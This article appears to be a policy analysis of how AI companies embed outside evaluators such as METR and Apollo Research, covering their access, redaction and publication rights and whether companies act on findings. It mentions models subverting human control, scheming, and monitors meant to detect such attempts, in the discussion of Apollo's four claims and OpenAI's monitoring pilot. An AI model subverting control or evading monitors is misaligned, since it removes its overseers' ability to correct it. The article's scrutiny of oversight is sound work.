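Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced in October, comes close to these conditions. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact narrow categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

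UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes a three-tier system. METR is the only organisation in the top tier, with employee-level access and the right to publish without Anthropic's permission. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

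Anthropic had previously named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. The joint group seems to conflict with the Forum's condition on other commercial business. Accenture could still do careful work, but an unfavourable report might put a much larger business relationship at risk.

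OpenAI had already tried a smaller arrangement in July and August, when two researchers from METR and Redwood tested its internal monitoring system using company devices under supervision. Soni and Mehraj write in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. The researchers also couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

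OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internals of models. The terms of the agreements vary widely.

| Evaluator | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Six people look for signs that models subvert human control, over four months | Approved staff contacts; OpenAI can withhold or redact some material |
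| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed; a second assessment is not final |
| Transluce | Assess OpenAI's alignment tests over six weeks | OpenAI approves the team and any extra access |
| Goodfire | Use model internals to monitor and debug training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to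 staff who are not on the approved list.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI's power to choose staff contacts and, in many cases, approve individual evaluators. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the evaluators' own announcements confirm many of these limits. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to screen evaluators who will see trade secrets, but choosing which employees they talk to is harder to defend, because it may exclude someone who knows about a problem.

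### Apollo's test of four claims

Apollo's assessment is organised around specific safety claims, which should make its conclusions easier to judge. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will test:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting human control.
2. Strong tests do not cause models to attempt subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during OpenAI's internal use.
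4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Each claim requires different evidence. To test the first, Apollo Research needs the training tasks, the rewards and versions of the model saved during training. Apollo has argued elsewhere that testing only the final version isn't enough to assess whether a model is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. The third claim requires records of how employees actually used the models, which even a perfect experiment on a test system couldn't replace.

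Apollo plans two public reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but it can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

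Apollo began using that right within weeks. In early December its research head, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole evaluation as covering part of one model's training. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, accused Meinke of misrepresenting the initial access. Chen said evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

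Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to tell how restrictive the company has been. One large training run may be a reasonable place to start testing the first claim, but it can't show how models behaved during internal use, so Apollo would need broader access to test the third. Nightingale's researchers expect that Apollo will probably have to report an inconclusive result. Such a report would still be useful if it explained which evidence was missing, because OpenAI could no longer present the assessment as support for the claim.

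### Deep access for a few or shallow access for many

Only someone with deep access can check claims about training or internal use, but the public has to trust a small group whose work it can't repeat. That group also has reasons to stay on good terms with the company. For example, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the model's raw reasoning text and a version without safeguards, but it had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and get OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve its report.

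Some agreements handle confidentiality better. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave METR private information about risks from agents they used internally. METR told readers that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still can't check the private evidence, but they know whether METR thinks something important is missing. Transluce will go further by reporting which access requests OpenAI approved or declined.

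Deep access is also concentrated among a few evaluators. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a weakness in its methods could affect what the public learns about both companies. Using more evaluators would reduce this danger, but each additional team increases the chance of a leak. Reuters reported that companies worry about embedded staff taking secrets to rivals. Supervised visits and company devices reduce the risk of leaks without giving the company control over the evaluators' conclusions.

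Members of the public have much shallower access, but many of them can test a model at once, in languages and situations that a small team wouldn't think of. They don't need a developer's approval to publish, and they can test the product after an embedded team has left. The Forum's letter therefore calls embedded evaluation a complement to public transparency and wider access for researchers.

Companies could make deep access more useful to everyone by releasing some of the evidence afterwards. An embedded team might need to keep training data and hidden reasoning private but could still publish its test code, run counts and transcripts from released models. Other researchers could then repeat part of the work and know which conclusions rested on evidence they couldn't see.

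### Whether companies act on the findings

Access is of limited use if companies ignore what evaluators find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. It classified 211 of the reports' 1,120 distinct findings as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

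Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company publicly described a particular remedy, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly connected it to the finding.

The study therefore measures how often outsiders can connect a finding to a remedy, and for most of the significant findings they can't. The 86% isn't the share of serious findings that companies ignored, because a company that quietly fixed a problem would count as not responding, and security concerns sometimes justify saying little about a fix. A public announcement counts as a response even if nobody has checked that the remedy works.

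Government action was also rare. The researchers found evidence that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or about 19%, and only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal procedures for companies to respond to findings, fix problems and have someone verify the fixes, drawing on oversight in industries such as food, drugs, transport and finance. In the monitoring pilot at OpenAI, such a procedure could have required someone to test the repairs before the company declared the flaws fixed.
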